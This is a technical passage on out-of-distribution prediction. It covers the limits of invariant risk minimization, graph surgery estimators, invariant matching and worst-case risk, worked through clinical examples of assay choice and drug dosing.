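
Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) tested the objective on a model of the data in which the right answer is known, in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. The target Y is 1 or −1. Some features have the same relation to Y in every environment. The other d_e features, called environmental features, have mean Y·μ_e, where μ_e differs between environments. The learner's only input is a mixture of these features. With a linear mixture and unlimited data, the best solution of the objective uses none of the environmental features if and only if there are more than d_e training environments.

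For example, suppose the environmental features are the background's greenness and brightness, each with independent normal noise of variance 1.

| Environment | Mean greenness | Mean brightness | Mean of their sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 3Y | Y | 4Y |
| Training 2 | Y | 3Y | 4Y |
| New | −3Y | −Y | −4Y |

Each feature's relation to Y changes between the two training environments, but their sum's relation to Y stays the same. The best weight for the sum is therefore the same in both, so the constraint allows a predictor to use the sum. Minimizing the objective favors using it, because the extra information lowers the training error. In the new environment, the sum predicts Y incorrectly. A third training environment in which both means are 3Y would rule out the sum and every other weighted combination of the two features. Images may have hundreds of environmental features, but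 few datasets come from hundreds of distinct environments.

Arjovsky and colleagues had proved a guarantee for the linear case that also needs many environments. They called this guarantee pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. They had no guarantee for non-linear features.

Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that the non-linear case is worse. They constructed a predictor that uses only the invariant features for inputs close to the training environments, and all the features for inputs outside that region. The share of training cases outside the region shrinks exponentially as d_e grows, so the penalty is almost zero. In an environment far from the training ones, nearly every case is outside the region, and the predictor behaves as if it came from ordinary training. If the correlations there are strongly reversed, it is wrong about almost every case. The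 theorem proves that such predictors exist, but not that training would find one. Still, they score almost the same as a truly invariant predictor on this objective and on that of risk extrapolation.

### When the penalty accepts features that are not invariant

Even with enough environments, the penalty can be zero for a feature that is not invariant. Arjovsky and colleagues raised this possibility but did not resolve it. Their main test used images of handwritten digits, coloured red or green. The label depends on whether the digit is below 5, but a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so shape predicts the label correctly in 75% of cases. Colour predicts it correctly in 80% and 90% of cases in the two training environments, but in only 10% in the test environment.

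In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduced this task to two inputs, X_1 for shape and X_2 for colour. Both inputs, like Y, are either 1 or −1. With the original percentages, the penalty leads to the right predictor. They then changed the percentages so that X_1 agrees with Y in 90% of cases in every environment, while X_2 agrees with Y in 80% of cases in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% in the test environment. The table gives half the expected squared error of each predictor, calculated without sampling error.

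| Predictor | Training, 80% | Training, 75% | Test, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact invariant risk minimization | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Best predictor with zero penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Exact invariant risk minimization ignores colour, but the version with the penalty relies on colour more than ordinary training does, even though colour is the weaker signal in both training environments. Its predictions are ±0.96 when shape and colour agree and ±0.29 when they disagree. In the first training environment, the correct values are ±0.95 and ±0.38. The predictions are therefore slightly too extreme in the common case, where shape and colour agree, and too close to zero in the rare case, where they disagree. These errors cancel exactly in the average E_e[(Φ(X) − Y)Φ(X)], but true invariance would require them to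 average zero at each predicted value.

Adding more environments of this type does not help. For a fixed predictor, that average is a linear function of how often colour agrees with Y, so if it is zero for two different frequencies, it is zero for all of them. Increasing λ makes the problem worse because it moves the solution from the first row of the table towards the third. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on coloured digits with these percentages, training with the penalty did about as well as ordinary training, so the failure was milder than the theory predicts.

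The choice of error measure can create a similar gap, even without the penalty. Kühne and colleagues give an example in which X_1 causes Y and Y causes X_2. Y equals X_1 with probability 3/4 in every environment. X_2 is a copy of Y with an error rate of 10%, 20% and 30% in the three training environments and 80% in the test environment. Suppose the measure is 0–1 loss, the share of wrong answers.

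| Rule | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Predict Y = X_1 | 75%, 75%, 75% | 75% |
| Predict Y = X_2 | 90%, 80%, 70% | 20% |

Given only X_2, the best rule in every training environment is to predict Y = X_2. X_2 therefore satisfies the constraint, and it scores better than X_1 on the objective because its average training accuracy is higher. But X_2 is not invariant, since the probability that Y = 1 given X_2 = 1 falls from 0.79 in the first training environment to 0.61 in the third. Under 0–1 loss, the best prediction stays the same because both probabilities are above one half. Kühne and colleagues point out that a loss minimised only by the true conditional mean, such as squared error, would fix this. The best prediction given X_2 would then differ between environments, and X_2 would violate the constraint.

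Even with squared error, invariant risk minimization can select the wrong invariant predictor. In another example by Kamath and colleagues, each input is −1, 0 or 1, and 0.3X_1 and 0.3X_2 are both truly invariant predictors. The first has a loss of 0.47 in every environment. The loss of the second ranges from about 0.455 to 0.50, because X_2 is 0, and so uninformative, more often in some environments than in others. If X_2 is rarely 0 in the training environments, invariant risk minimization selects the second predictor, which has the higher worst-case risk.

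In finite samples, chance differences between environments probably leave no useful feature that satisfies the constraint exactly. Kamath and colleagues imitated these differences by changing the percentages in a solvable problem by half a percentage point or less. The only zero-penalty solution they then found was to predict 0 for every case. A moderate λ tolerates such noise, but there is no established way to choose it from training data. Arjovsky and colleagues chose their settings for the coloured digits partly by accuracy in the test environment, which would not be available in practice. According to *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026), the reported gains over ordinary training often cannot be reproduced.

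### Choosing variables or learning functions

Suppose now that the method works perfectly and finds a feature that is truly invariant in training. Kühne and colleagues show how it can still fail. All the noise terms in their example are independent, with mean zero and variance 1:

Y = ε_Y

X_1 = δ + Y + ε_1

X_2 = δ + ε_2

The shift δ differs between environments. For example, X_1 could be a laboratory's measurement of Y, X_2 the same instrument's reading of a blank sample, and δ the instrument's calibration error. The stable blanket is empty, so the predictor based on it returns the mean of Y, which is 0, and has a squared error of 1. But the calibration error cancels in X_1 − X_2, so the predictor (X_1 − X_2)/3 has a squared error of 2/3 in every training environment.

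No test for invariance on the training data would reject this feature, because the mean of Y given the feature, the distributions of the predictions and residuals, and the risk are all the same in every training environment. But the shifts cancel only if both readings shift by the same amount. If they shift by δ_1 and δ_2, the error is 2/3 + (δ_1 − δ_2)²/9, which exceeds 1 once the shifts differ by more than about 1.7. If X_1 alone becomes pure noise, for example because part of the instrument breaks, the error is 1 + (2 + δ²)/9.

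| Predictor | Equal shifts | Shifts that differ by 3 | X_1 is noise, δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 (stable blanket) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (X_1 − X_2)/3 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 1.22 |

The learned function is better if future shifts follow the same pattern as those in training, and the subset is better if the variables may shift separately. A method that selects variables cannot exploit shifts that cancel each other out, but it does not depend on them either. Its guarantee covers any change in the mechanisms of the mutable variables, provided that the selected subset is invariant under such changes. Kühne and colleagues accept that functions can be preferable when the possible shifts are known and limited. They favour subsets when little is known about future shifts. They also favour them because a subset is easier to audit and only its members need to be measured.

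An analyst who has recorded variables such as age, dose and test results can choose between the two approaches based on which shifts are plausible. An analyst working with raw images usually can't, and has to accept the assumption about future shifts that is built into the method.

### What recent guarantees assume

A guarantee for learned features needs some assumption about how environments differ. Kamath and colleagues prove that continuous change in the distribution across environments is not enough, because the distribution may start to change in a new way outside the training range. If the probabilities are analytic functions of some parameter, so their behaviour in a small range fixes their behaviour everywhere, then almost any two environments determine the invariant predictors, at least when X and Y have finitely many values. This result applies to the exact constraint, while their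 proof for the penalty needs a continuum of environments.

In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) assume that all variables are jointly normal, that the invariant features have the same distribution everywhere, and that the environments differ in every direction in which the other features can vary. They find that the diversity of the environments matters more than their number. When the shifts between environments are twice as large, a quarter as many samples are enough. But m environments can differ in at most m − 1 independent directions, so the assumption that they differ in every direction requires more environments than there are unstable dimensions, as Rosenfeld and colleagues also found. Zhou and colleagues also construct problems where an exhaustive search can find the invariant feature from a moderate amount of data but no fast algorithm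 can. This result depends on an unproved assumption that a related problem is hard.

*Should Bias be Eliminated?* (2025) assumes the same number of environments but allows non-linear features. Its proof assumes that an invertible function generates the data from hidden variables, and that there is one more environment than there are changing hidden variables, with linearly independent effects. The learner must reproduce the full distribution of the inputs in each environment, which for images is much harder than predicting a label. A small penalty is not enough, so the result is consistent with the non-linear failure that Rosenfeld and colleagues found.

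*Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) needs only two auxiliary environments, but every noise term in the causal model must shift between them. The paper shows that data can reveal violations of this condition, an advantage over most assumptions of this type. The result covers only causal models of observed variables, so it does not show how to learn such variables from pixels.

All these methods also have to decide which type of invariance to look for. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, distinguish three causal structures, each with its own condition on the features Φ(X):

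- If Y causes X, the distribution of Φ(X) given Y should be the same in every environment.
- If X causes Y and a hidden variable influences X, the distribution of Y given Φ(X) should be the same.
- If part of X causes Y, and a hidden variable influences both Y and another part of X, the distribution of Φ(X) itself should be the same.

Enforcing the wrong condition can remove information that predicts Y. For example, if X causes Y, the first condition may force the model to discard the causal signal. For features that predict well, Behnam and Wang's method measures how badly they violate each condition and gradually puts more weight on the condition that is easiest to satisfy. Its guarantees assume that one of the three structures is correct, that noise is additive, that the environments are diverse, and that environments act through hidden variables without directly changing the relation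 between X and Y. The clinics with two assays violate the last assumption because their policies act directly on the choice of assay.

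## How can a predictor discount the mechanisms that change?

Variable selection either uses a covariate or ignores it. In the clinic example, it ignores a good assay because its result depends on a choice that staff make differently in each clinic. With a causal graph, a predictor can keep both the choice and the result as inputs and remove only the mechanism that changes. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2019) proposed the graph surgery estimator to do this.

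### The surgery predictor

The analyst starts with a causal graph and marks the mutable variables, M. The next step is to delete every arrow into a mutable variable. The prediction is then the expected value of Y in the altered graph, with each mutable variable set to the value it actually had:

f_S'(x) = E[Y | x_S', do(x_M)]

Here S' is a subset of the stable variables. The do-operator describes a hypothetical world in which the patient got the same assay for reasons unrelated to the disease. Nobody actually intervenes on the patient. As *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (2026) points out, the altered graph depends only on which variables are set, not on their values, so one altered graph is enough for all patients.

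The formula follows from the factorization of the joint distribution into mechanisms. Setting the mutable variables removes their factors, and dividing by the total over all values of Y turns the remaining product into a probability. With the whole stable set,

P(y | x_S, do(x_M)) = P(y | pa(y)) ∏ P(x_i | pa(x_i)) / Σ_y' P(y' | pa(y)) ∏ P(x_i | pa(x_i))

Both products run over the stable variables, and in the denominator y' replaces y wherever Y is a parent. For a continuous Y, the sum becomes an integral. For a smaller subset S', one first sums the product over the values of the omitted stable variables. None of the factors change, so the surgery predictor is the same function in every environment. Unlike the invariance tests, it can be learned from a single environment if the graph is known.

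Factors that do not contain y cancel, leaving the mechanisms of Y and its stable children. The ordinary probability P^e(y | x) also contains the mechanisms of Y's mutable children. So if Y has no mutable children, surgery does not change this probability, and the predictor is the ordinary conditional mean given all covariates.

### Surgery in the clinics with two assays

In the clinic example, the mutable variable is the choice of assay, X_M, and the stable variable is the result, X_1. After a positive result on assay 1, the surgery value is

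P(Y = 1 | X_1 = 1, do(X_M = 1)) = (0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/9) = 0.5

The ordinary probability also depends on q_1 and q_0, the shares of sick and healthy patients who get assay 1. It is easiest to compare the two as odds, the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease:

odds = (0.1 / 0.9) × (q_1 / q_0) × (1 / (1/9)) = q_1 / q_0

The first factor is the odds before any test, the second is the evidence from the choice of assay, and the third is the evidence from the result. Surgery removes the second factor, which leaves odds of 1. The table compares two clinics that both give assay 1 to half their healthy patients.

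| Assay and result | Ordinary, 90% of the sick get assay 1 | Ordinary, 10% of the sick get assay 1 | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assay 1, positive | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Assay 1, negative | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Assay 0, positive | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Assay 0, negative | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

The surgery predictor still uses X_M, the choice of assay, to interpret the test result, because a positive result is much stronger evidence of disease on assay 1 than on assay 0. It does not treat the choice of assay itself as evidence of disease.

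A stable value can still be wrong. In the first clinic, the surgery predictor gives patients with a positive result on assay 1 a 0.5 probability of being sick, but 64% of them are. Its probabilities are correct in clinics where the choice of assay is unrelated to the disease (q_1 = q_0), and no predictor has a lower expected squared error in those clinics. If such a clinic gives each assay to half its patients, the surgery predictor's error is 0.07, compared with 0.09 for the stable blanket, which assigns everyone a probability of 0.1.

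### What variable selection discards

Surgery does not always add information. In the lung example, the drug dose X_4 is a mutable child of the severity Y, and the side effect X_5 depends only on the dose. The factor P(x_5 | x_4) does not contain y, so it cancels, and surgery gives the same predictor as the stable blanket, with an error of 0.50.

Suppose instead that severe disease also makes the side effect worse:

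X_5 = X_4 + Y + noise

The stable blanket still excludes X_5, but surgery uses it. Once the dose is treated as set, X_5 − X_4 is simply a noisy measurement of Y, and the surgery predictor is the average of three such measurements:

f_S(x) = [x_1 + (x_2 − x_3) + (x_5 − x_4)] / 3

Its error is 0.33 in every hospital, whatever the dosing policy. Unlike the difference between two laboratory readings that cancelled a calibration error, X_5 − X_4 is safe under any change in dosing, as long as the mechanism of the side effect is stable, as the graph assumes.

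Subbaswamy and colleagues proved that every predictor based on an invariant subset is also a surgery predictor for some choice of stable variables, but that the converse is false. In some problems, the only invariant subset is empty, but surgery can still use the covariates.

### Hidden variables

Every common cause so far has been recorded in the data, but the main example from Subbaswamy and colleagues has an unrecorded one. A hospital wants to predict lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer. It also raises the risk of heart disease, so doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers. Lung cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves the pain. The data do not include smoking, and prescribing habits differ between hospitals.

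Aspirin use is a collider between the local prescribing policy and smoking, and chest pain is its descendant. Using either one makes the prediction depend on the policy, so the only invariant subset is empty. With Y for cancer, X_M for aspirin and X_1 for pain, the surgery predictor is proportional to

P(y) P(x_1 | x_M, y)

This is the same formula as for the assays. Estimating both factors requires no data on smoking, because smoking adds no information about pain once aspirin use and cancer are known.

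Other hidden variables cause a more serious problem. Suppose some patients have back injuries, also unrecorded, which cause chest pain and lead them to take aspirin. The data then reflect both aspirin's effect on pain and the tendency of people in pain to take aspirin, and no calculation on the recorded variables can separate the two. The interventional distribution is not identified, meaning that two causal models with this graph can imply the same distribution of the recorded variables but different effects of setting the variable.

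The effect of setting a single mutable variable is identified if no chain of hidden common causes links it to one of its children. This sufficient condition holds when smoking links aspirin to cancer, which is not a child of aspirin, but fails when back injuries link aspirin to pain, which is one. For the general case, Subbaswamy and colleagues use the ID algorithm, developed by Jin Tian, Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl. It returns a formula in terms of the recorded data whenever one exists and reports failure otherwise.

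Some of these formulas are not obvious. In the earlier example, half the patients are severe cases, and 40% of severe cases and 80% of mild ones recover with a drug. Suppose the hospital no longer records severity, but does record whether a doctor prescribed the drug, X_M, and whether the drug is in the patient's blood, X_1. Some patients skip the drug and others get it elsewhere, but neither depends on severity, and a prescription affects recovery only through the drug.

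No invariant subset exists here, not even the empty one, because a change in prescribing changes how many patients recover. But the surgery value is identified:

P(y | x_1, do(x_M)) = Σ_m P(y | m, x_1) P(m)

The sum runs over patients with and without a prescription. Here is the calculation for patients with the drug in their blood, in two hospitals with different policies.

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
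|---|---|---|
| Severe cases who get a prescription | 90% | 50% |
| Mild cases who get a prescription | 10% | 10% |
| All patients who get a prescription | 50% | 30% |
| Recovery rate with a prescription | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Recovery rate without one | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Surgery value | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Both factors in the sum change with the policy, but the changes cancel exactly. The surgery value here does not depend on whether the patient had a prescription. In such cases, Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that the surgery predictor has the lowest worst-case squared error of all continuous predictors, including unstable ones.

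### How the estimator picks its stable variables

The surgery value given the whole stable set may not be identified even when the value given a smaller subset is. In the example with back injuries, one cannot use pain, but one can still predict the overall rate of cancer. Subbaswamy and colleagues therefore search all subsets:

1. For each subset S' of the stable variables, run the ID algorithm to see whether P(y | x_S', do(x_M)) is identified.
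2. Fit the resulting formula to the training data, using any type of model for its factors.
3. Measure the error of each fitted predictor on held-out data from the training environment.
4. Return the predictor with the smallest error.

If the graph is right, whatever the search returns is stable, and the search fails only if no stable surgery predictor exists.

In the clinic that gives assay 1 to 90% of its sick patients, the choice is between using the test result and using no stable variable. The expected squared error is 0.048 with the test result and 0.090 without it, so the search selects the test result. But these errors are for the clinic that supplied the data, and the subset with the lowest error there need not have the lowest worst-case risk.

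### Estimating the predictor by shuffling

With two yes-or-no covariates, one can count cases and put the shares into the formula. With many continuous covariates, the sums become difficult integrals. Liu and colleagues avoid them by constructing an artificial dataset in which the mutable variables are unrelated to their causes:

1. Shuffle the values of the mutable variables across patients. This keeps their distribution but breaks the link with their parents.
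2. Regenerate every descendant of a mutable variable from its parents' new values, using an equation fitted to the original data. Do this in causal order.
3. Fit an ordinary regression of Y on x_S' and x_M in the new data.

Among 1,000 patients in the clinic that gives assay 1 to 90% of the sick and half of the healthy, 100 are sick and 900 are healthy. Assay 1 goes to 90 of the sick patients and 450 of the healthy ones. It is positive for all 90 of those sick patients and for 50 of the healthy ones, so the ordinary probability that a patient who tests positive on assay 1 is sick is 90/140, or about 0.64.

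Overall, 54% of patients get assay 1. After shuffling, this is the expected share among both the sick and the healthy, so 54 sick and 486 healthy patients are assigned to assay 1. Their old results came from whichever assay they really had, so each patient needs a new result, drawn from the table of positive results. All 54 sick patients test positive, and so do 54 of the healthy ones (one in nine). The share of sick patients among the positives is now 0.5, the surgery value. If we kept the old results, the share would be about 0.26, because many of the "assay 1" results would really come from the uninformative assay.

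Each regenerated variable needs a fitted equation, and errors in that equation carry over into the predictor. Liu and colleagues therefore identify the fewest variables one must regenerate when using the whole stable set. These are the stable children of Y that descend from a mutable child of Y. In the lung example with the extra arrow, one shuffles only the dose and regenerates only the side effect.

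Shuffling also creates combinations that are rare in the original data, such as mild disease with a very high dose. If doctors never prescribe that dose for mild disease, the data do not show what the side effect would be, and the fitted equation has to extrapolate. Similarly, a clinic that never gives assay 1 to healthy patients cannot learn how often the assay gives false positives.

### When the mechanism of Y changes

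If the mechanism of Y itself changes, as when a disease is more common in some regions than in others, no invariant subset exists, not even the empty one. Surgery can still give a stable predictor by also deleting the arrows into Y and using only the mechanisms of Y's stable children.

In the clinic example this removes the factor P(y) from the formula. The value after a positive result on assay 1 becomes

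1 / (1 + 1/9) = 0.9

On assay 0, the value is 0.5 whatever the result. The predictor in effect gives sickness and health equal probability before the test. That is a poor assumption for a disease that affects one patient in ten, where the surgery value with the correct P(Y) is 0.5 and the stable value is 0.9. The stable value is still useful for ranking patients, and anyone who knows the local frequency of the disease can convert it into a probability. At a frequency of 2%, for example, 0.9 becomes 0.16.

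Subbaswamy and colleagues also try this version when the mechanism of Y is stable, because some distributions can be identified only after more arrows are deleted.

Measurements from the new environment can recover more, even without any values of Y. Du and Xiang (2022) show how in *Learning Invariant Representations under General Interventions on the Response*, which deals with linear models. In their first example,

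Y = aX_1 + X_2 + noise

X_3 = Y + X_1 + noise

The coefficient a differs between environments. X_1, X_2 and the two noise terms are independent, with mean zero and variance 1. The best prediction of Y from all three covariates is

E[Y | X] = ½(a − 1)X_1 + ½X_2 + ½X_3

One cannot use it directly in a new environment, because a is unknown there and there are no values of Y from which to estimate it. But X_3 is an effect of Y, so the relation between the covariates also depends on a. A regression of X_3 on X_1 and X_2, which needs no values of Y, gives the prediction

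R = (a + 1)X_1 + X_2

Substituting R into the previous formula eliminates a:

E[Y | X] = ½R − X_1 + ½X_3

The coefficients ½, −1 and ½ are the same in every environment, which Du and Xiang call the invariant matching property. A predictor can learn them from the training environments, then recompute R from the new environment's covariates. The table compares this method with two alternatives, assuming unlimited data.

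| Predictor | Error, a = 1 | Error, a = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression, trained where a = 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Surgery with Y also set, X_3 − X_1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Invariant matching | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Surgery has a constant error but discards all the information about Y in its causes. Matching keeps that information but requires covariates from the new environment, so one cannot fully prepare the predictor in advance. Matching also needs at least two training environments with different values of a, because within one environment R is a combination of X_1 and X_2, and the regression cannot determine the weight on R.

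The method fails if Y has no children, because the covariates then carry no information about the change. Du and Xiang's general result requires a child whose mechanism is stable and which does not descend from a mutable child. A change in the noise variance of Y is also a problem because it alters how much weight X_3 should get. One can still recover the expected value of Y given its causes, here R − X_1, but predicting with it ignores the extra information in X_3.

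### Conditional, interventional and counterfactual distributions

Variable selection and surgery are two of the three ways to obtain a stable prediction that Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2022) arranged in a hierarchy in *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-Stable Learning Algorithms*. They mark individual arrows as unstable, not whole variables, so one cause of a variable can have a changing influence while another cause's influence stays fixed.

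For example, suppose that body weight is unrecorded and affects both the severity of a lung disease and the dose of a drug. The effect of weight on dose is the same everywhere, but doctors differ in how strongly they adjust the dose to severity:

Y = X_1 + weight + noise

X_4 = cY + weight + noise

X_5 = X_4 + Y + noise

X_1 is exposure to dust, X_4 the dose and X_5 the side effect. The only unstable arrow is Y → X_4, whose strength c differs between hospitals. Exposure, weight and the noise terms are independent, and each has variance 1.

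| Level | Distribution | What it removes | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, conditional | P(Y given X_1) | all information in the dose and the side effect | 2.00 |
| 2, interventional | P(Y given X_1 and X_5, do(X_4)) | both arrows into the dose | 0.67 |
| 3, counterfactual | P(Y given X_1, X_5 and the dose at zero severity) | only the arrow from severity to dose | 0.60 |

Level 2 recovers the information in the side effect but discards a clue about severity in the dose. A high dose suggests a heavy patient, and heavy patients tend to have more severe disease. Level 3 keeps this clue by using a counterfactual dose, the one the same patient would have received if the severity had been zero.

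A conditional distribution can always be learned from the training data. At the higher levels, an interventional distribution has to be identified, and counterfactuals usually also require assumptions about the form of the equations, such as linearity. In this example, computing the dose at zero severity also requires subtracting cY from the actual dose, but Y is what one is trying to predict. The figure of 0.60 therefore measures the information that surgery discards, not an error that one can readily achieve.

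The levels are nested: every stable conditional distribution is also a stable interventional one, and every stable interventional distribution is also a stable counterfactual one. It is therefore worth looking for a surgery predictor even when no invariant subset exists, as the example with the unrecorded severity showed. If no stable distribution exists at level 3, none exists at all. Subbaswamy and colleagues gave a complete search procedure for level 2 but left one for level 3 as an open problem.

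A more practical use of level 3 is to replace a mutable mechanism with a chosen one instead of deleting it. In the clinic example, one could choose a policy that gives assay 1 to 20% of sick patients and 50% of healthy ones. Under the ordinary probabilities for that policy, a positive result on assay 1 would mean a 0.29 probability of disease in every clinic. To learn such a predictor, one weights each training case by how much more or less likely its assay would be under the chosen policy than it was in the training data. Surgery is the special case in which the chosen policy ignores the disease. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that, for a yes-or-no target and a bounded error measure, some policy gives the lowest worst-case risk, and that this policy is not always the one that corresponds to surgery.

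### Dependence on the graph

All three levels depend on the graph, and one missing arrow can make a supposedly stable predictor unstable. If some clinics store their samples badly, for example, the accuracy of the assays varies between clinics, so X_1 is also mutable and the surgery value of 0.5 is no longer guaranteed. Subbaswamy and colleagues later found that their own estimator gave unstable predictions of bicycle rentals when they split the data by month, which suggested that their proposed graph or list of changes was wrong.

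Data from several environments can help to build the graph. Liu and colleagues mark a covariate as mutable if it depends on the environment no matter which other variables one conditions on. Such tests often leave several graphs possible. One can then fit a predictor for each graph, but choosing between the predictors requires data from a new environment. One can instead look for a distribution that is stable in every remaining graph, which is safer but may leave less information to use.

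Unlike invariant risk minimization, a graph explicitly lists the changes that the predictor can withstand, an advantage that Subbaswamy and colleagues stress. For example, if the predictor can withstand a change in the choice of assay but not in the chemistry, a doctor can check whether the chemistry is the same at a new clinic before using the predictor there.

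## Is it always best to use all the stable information?

Surgery gives a separate predictor for each subset S' of the stable variables. In the assay example there are two. One uses the test result, and the other assigns every patient a probability of 0.1. Both are the same function in every clinic, so stability gives no reason to prefer either. Liu and colleagues ask which subset has the lowest worst-case risk:

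S* = the subset S' of S that minimises max over e in ℰ of R_e(f_S')

Here f_S' is the surgery predictor for S'. Liu and colleagues found a condition on the causal graph that guarantees that S* is the whole stable set, S. They also showed that when the condition fails, a predictor that ignores some stable information can have a lower worst-case risk than one that uses all of it.

### Why the whole stable set seems the right choice

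Within a single distribution, adding covariates never increases the expected squared error of the conditional mean. Something similar holds across environments for invariant subsets. Among predictors that avoid the mutable children of Y and their descendants, the one based on the stable blanket has the lowest error in every environment. The minimax theorem of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also favors using all the stable information, and Liu and colleagues cite such results to explain why their own finding is surprising. Subbaswamy and colleagues describe the surgery estimator as optimal among all relations that carry over to new environments without adjustment.

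This reasoning has a gap. The surgery predictor that uses S is the conditional mean in the altered distribution, where the mutable variables no longer depend on Y. If a clinic chose assays at random, no predictor could beat this predictor. But in most clinics the choice of assay depends on the disease. The surgery predictor is then usually not the conditional mean, so the rule that extra information never hurts does not apply.

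### The graphical condition

Liu and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 assumes that all environments share one graph, that no hidden variable influences two recorded ones, and that the mechanism of Y never changes. As before, CH_mut(Y) stands for the mutable children of Y. Let W contain their other descendants:

W = DE(CH_mut(Y)) \ CH_mut(Y)

By the theorem, S* = S if Y has no arrow into W. Any mutable variable that Y points to is already in CH_mut(Y), so this condition can fail only if a stable child of Y descends from a mutable child of Y.

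| Example | Mutable children of Y | W | Arrow from Y into W? | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung disease, side effect depends only on the dose | dose | side effect | no | holds |
| Lung disease, severity also worsens the side effect | dose | side effect | yes | fails |
| Two assays | choice of assay | test result | yes | fails |

Kühne and colleagues use the same condition in a different notation:

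CH(Y) ∩ DE(CH_mut(Y)) ⊆ CH_mut(Y)

Every child of Y that descends from a mutable child is itself a mutable child, so W contains no child of Y.

An analyst can test the condition without knowing the whole graph. Every variable in W descends from Y, so any arrow between Y and W must point away from Y. The analyst therefore only needs to find W and check whether Y is adjacent to any variable in it, meaning that the two remain dependent whichever other variables one conditions on. Liu and colleagues prove that the training distributions determine whether the condition holds, assuming faithfulness and that every mutable mechanism differs between at least two training environments. With limited data, the test may miss a weak arrow. For example, if severe disease worsens the side effect only slightly, the analyst may wrongly conclude that the condition holds.

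### Why the condition works

When the condition holds, the do-operator drops out of the formula and the surgery predictor becomes an ordinary conditional mean. To see why, recall that only the mechanisms of Y and its stable children contribute to the surgery value:

P(y | x_S, do(x_M)) ∝ P(y | pa(y)) ∏ P(x_i | pa(x_i)), with i running over the stable children of Y

Under the condition, no variable in this product belongs to F(Y), the set of mutable children of Y and all their descendants. A stable child that is in F(Y), or has a parent in F(Y), would descend from a mutable child, which violates the condition. A parent of Y in F(Y) would create a loop in the graph.

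Now suppose that, instead of using surgery, one simply discards the variables in F(Y) and predicts Y from the other covariates. F(Y) contains all its own descendants, so discarding it leaves the mechanisms of the remaining variables as they were. The ordinary probability of Y given the remaining covariates is therefore proportional to the product of their mechanisms and that of Y. The factors without y cancel again, which leaves the same product as surgery:

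P(y | x_S, do(x_M)) = P(y | all covariates outside F(Y)) = P(y | x_SB(Y))

The last step holds because the covariates outside F(Y) add nothing to the stable blanket. So under the graphical condition, the stable-blanket predictor is the same function as the surgery predictor that uses the whole stable set, as Kühne and colleagues also point out. In the first lung example, where both methods gave the same predictor, the product is P(y | x_1) P(x_2 | y, x_3).

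Liu and colleagues also prove the converse, that under faithfulness the do-operator can drop out only if the condition holds. When severity also worsens the side effect, the product gains the factor P(x_5 | x_4, y). An ordinary conditional probability that includes the dose x_4 would also reflect the doctors' dosing policy, while one without the dose can't separate the drug's contribution to the side effect from the disease's.

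Liu and colleagues complete the proof that S* = S by applying the minimax theorem of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, which covers ordinary conditional means given an invariant subset.

### A test result that raises the worst-case risk

The condition fails in the assay example because the test result is both a stable child of the disease and a descendant of the choice of assay. The surgery predictor that uses the result returns 0.5 after a positive result on assay 1, 0 after a negative result on assay 1, and 0.1 after any result on assay 0.

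Suppose first that everyone gets assay 1. All sick patients test positive, and each has a squared error of (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25. One in nine healthy patients also tests positive, again with an error of 0.25, and the other healthy patients have no error. The risk is

0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × (1/9) × 0.25 = 0.050

Now suppose that only the healthy patients get assay 1. The false positives contribute as much as before, but the sick patients are all on assay 0, where the prediction is 0.1 and the squared error is 0.9² = 0.81. The risk is

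0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × (1/9) × 0.25 = 0.106

No other policy gives this predictor a higher risk. Always predicting 0.1 gives a risk of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.090 in every clinic. The last column of the table shows an ordinary predictor, without surgery, from a clinic that gives assay 1 to 90% of its sick patients and half of its healthy ones.

| Who gets assay 1 | Always 0.1 | Surgery with the test result | Ordinary predictor |
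|---|---|---|---|
| everyone | 0.090 | 0.050 | 0.054 |
| only the sick | 0.090 | 0.034 | 0.013 |
| nobody | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.096 |
| only the healthy | 0.090 | 0.106 | 0.137 |

Surgery protects against changes in policy, since its worst-case risk is well below the ordinary predictor's. But ignoring the test result lowers the worst-case risk further, so S* is the empty set here, even though the chemistry of the assays never changes and the graph is correct.

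Predicting 0.5 after a positive result on assay 1 is a compromise between sick and healthy patients. It raises the error for healthy patients with false positives and lowers it for sick patients with true positives. When the choice of assay is unrelated to the disease, the decrease outweighs the increase. But if a clinic gives assay 1 only to healthy patients, every positive is false, so predicting 0.5 only raises the error.

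No clinic is likely to have exactly this policy, because staff don't know who is sick. But a clinic might have a milder version, using the good assay for routine check-ups, where most people are healthy, and a quick, useless one for patients who arrive with symptoms. The surgery predictor has a higher risk than the constant one wherever healthy patients are more than 3.5 times as likely as sick ones to get assay 1. In the earlier example, where the clinic gives assay 1 to 80% of healthy patients and 20% of sick ones, the surgery predictor's risk is 0.092.

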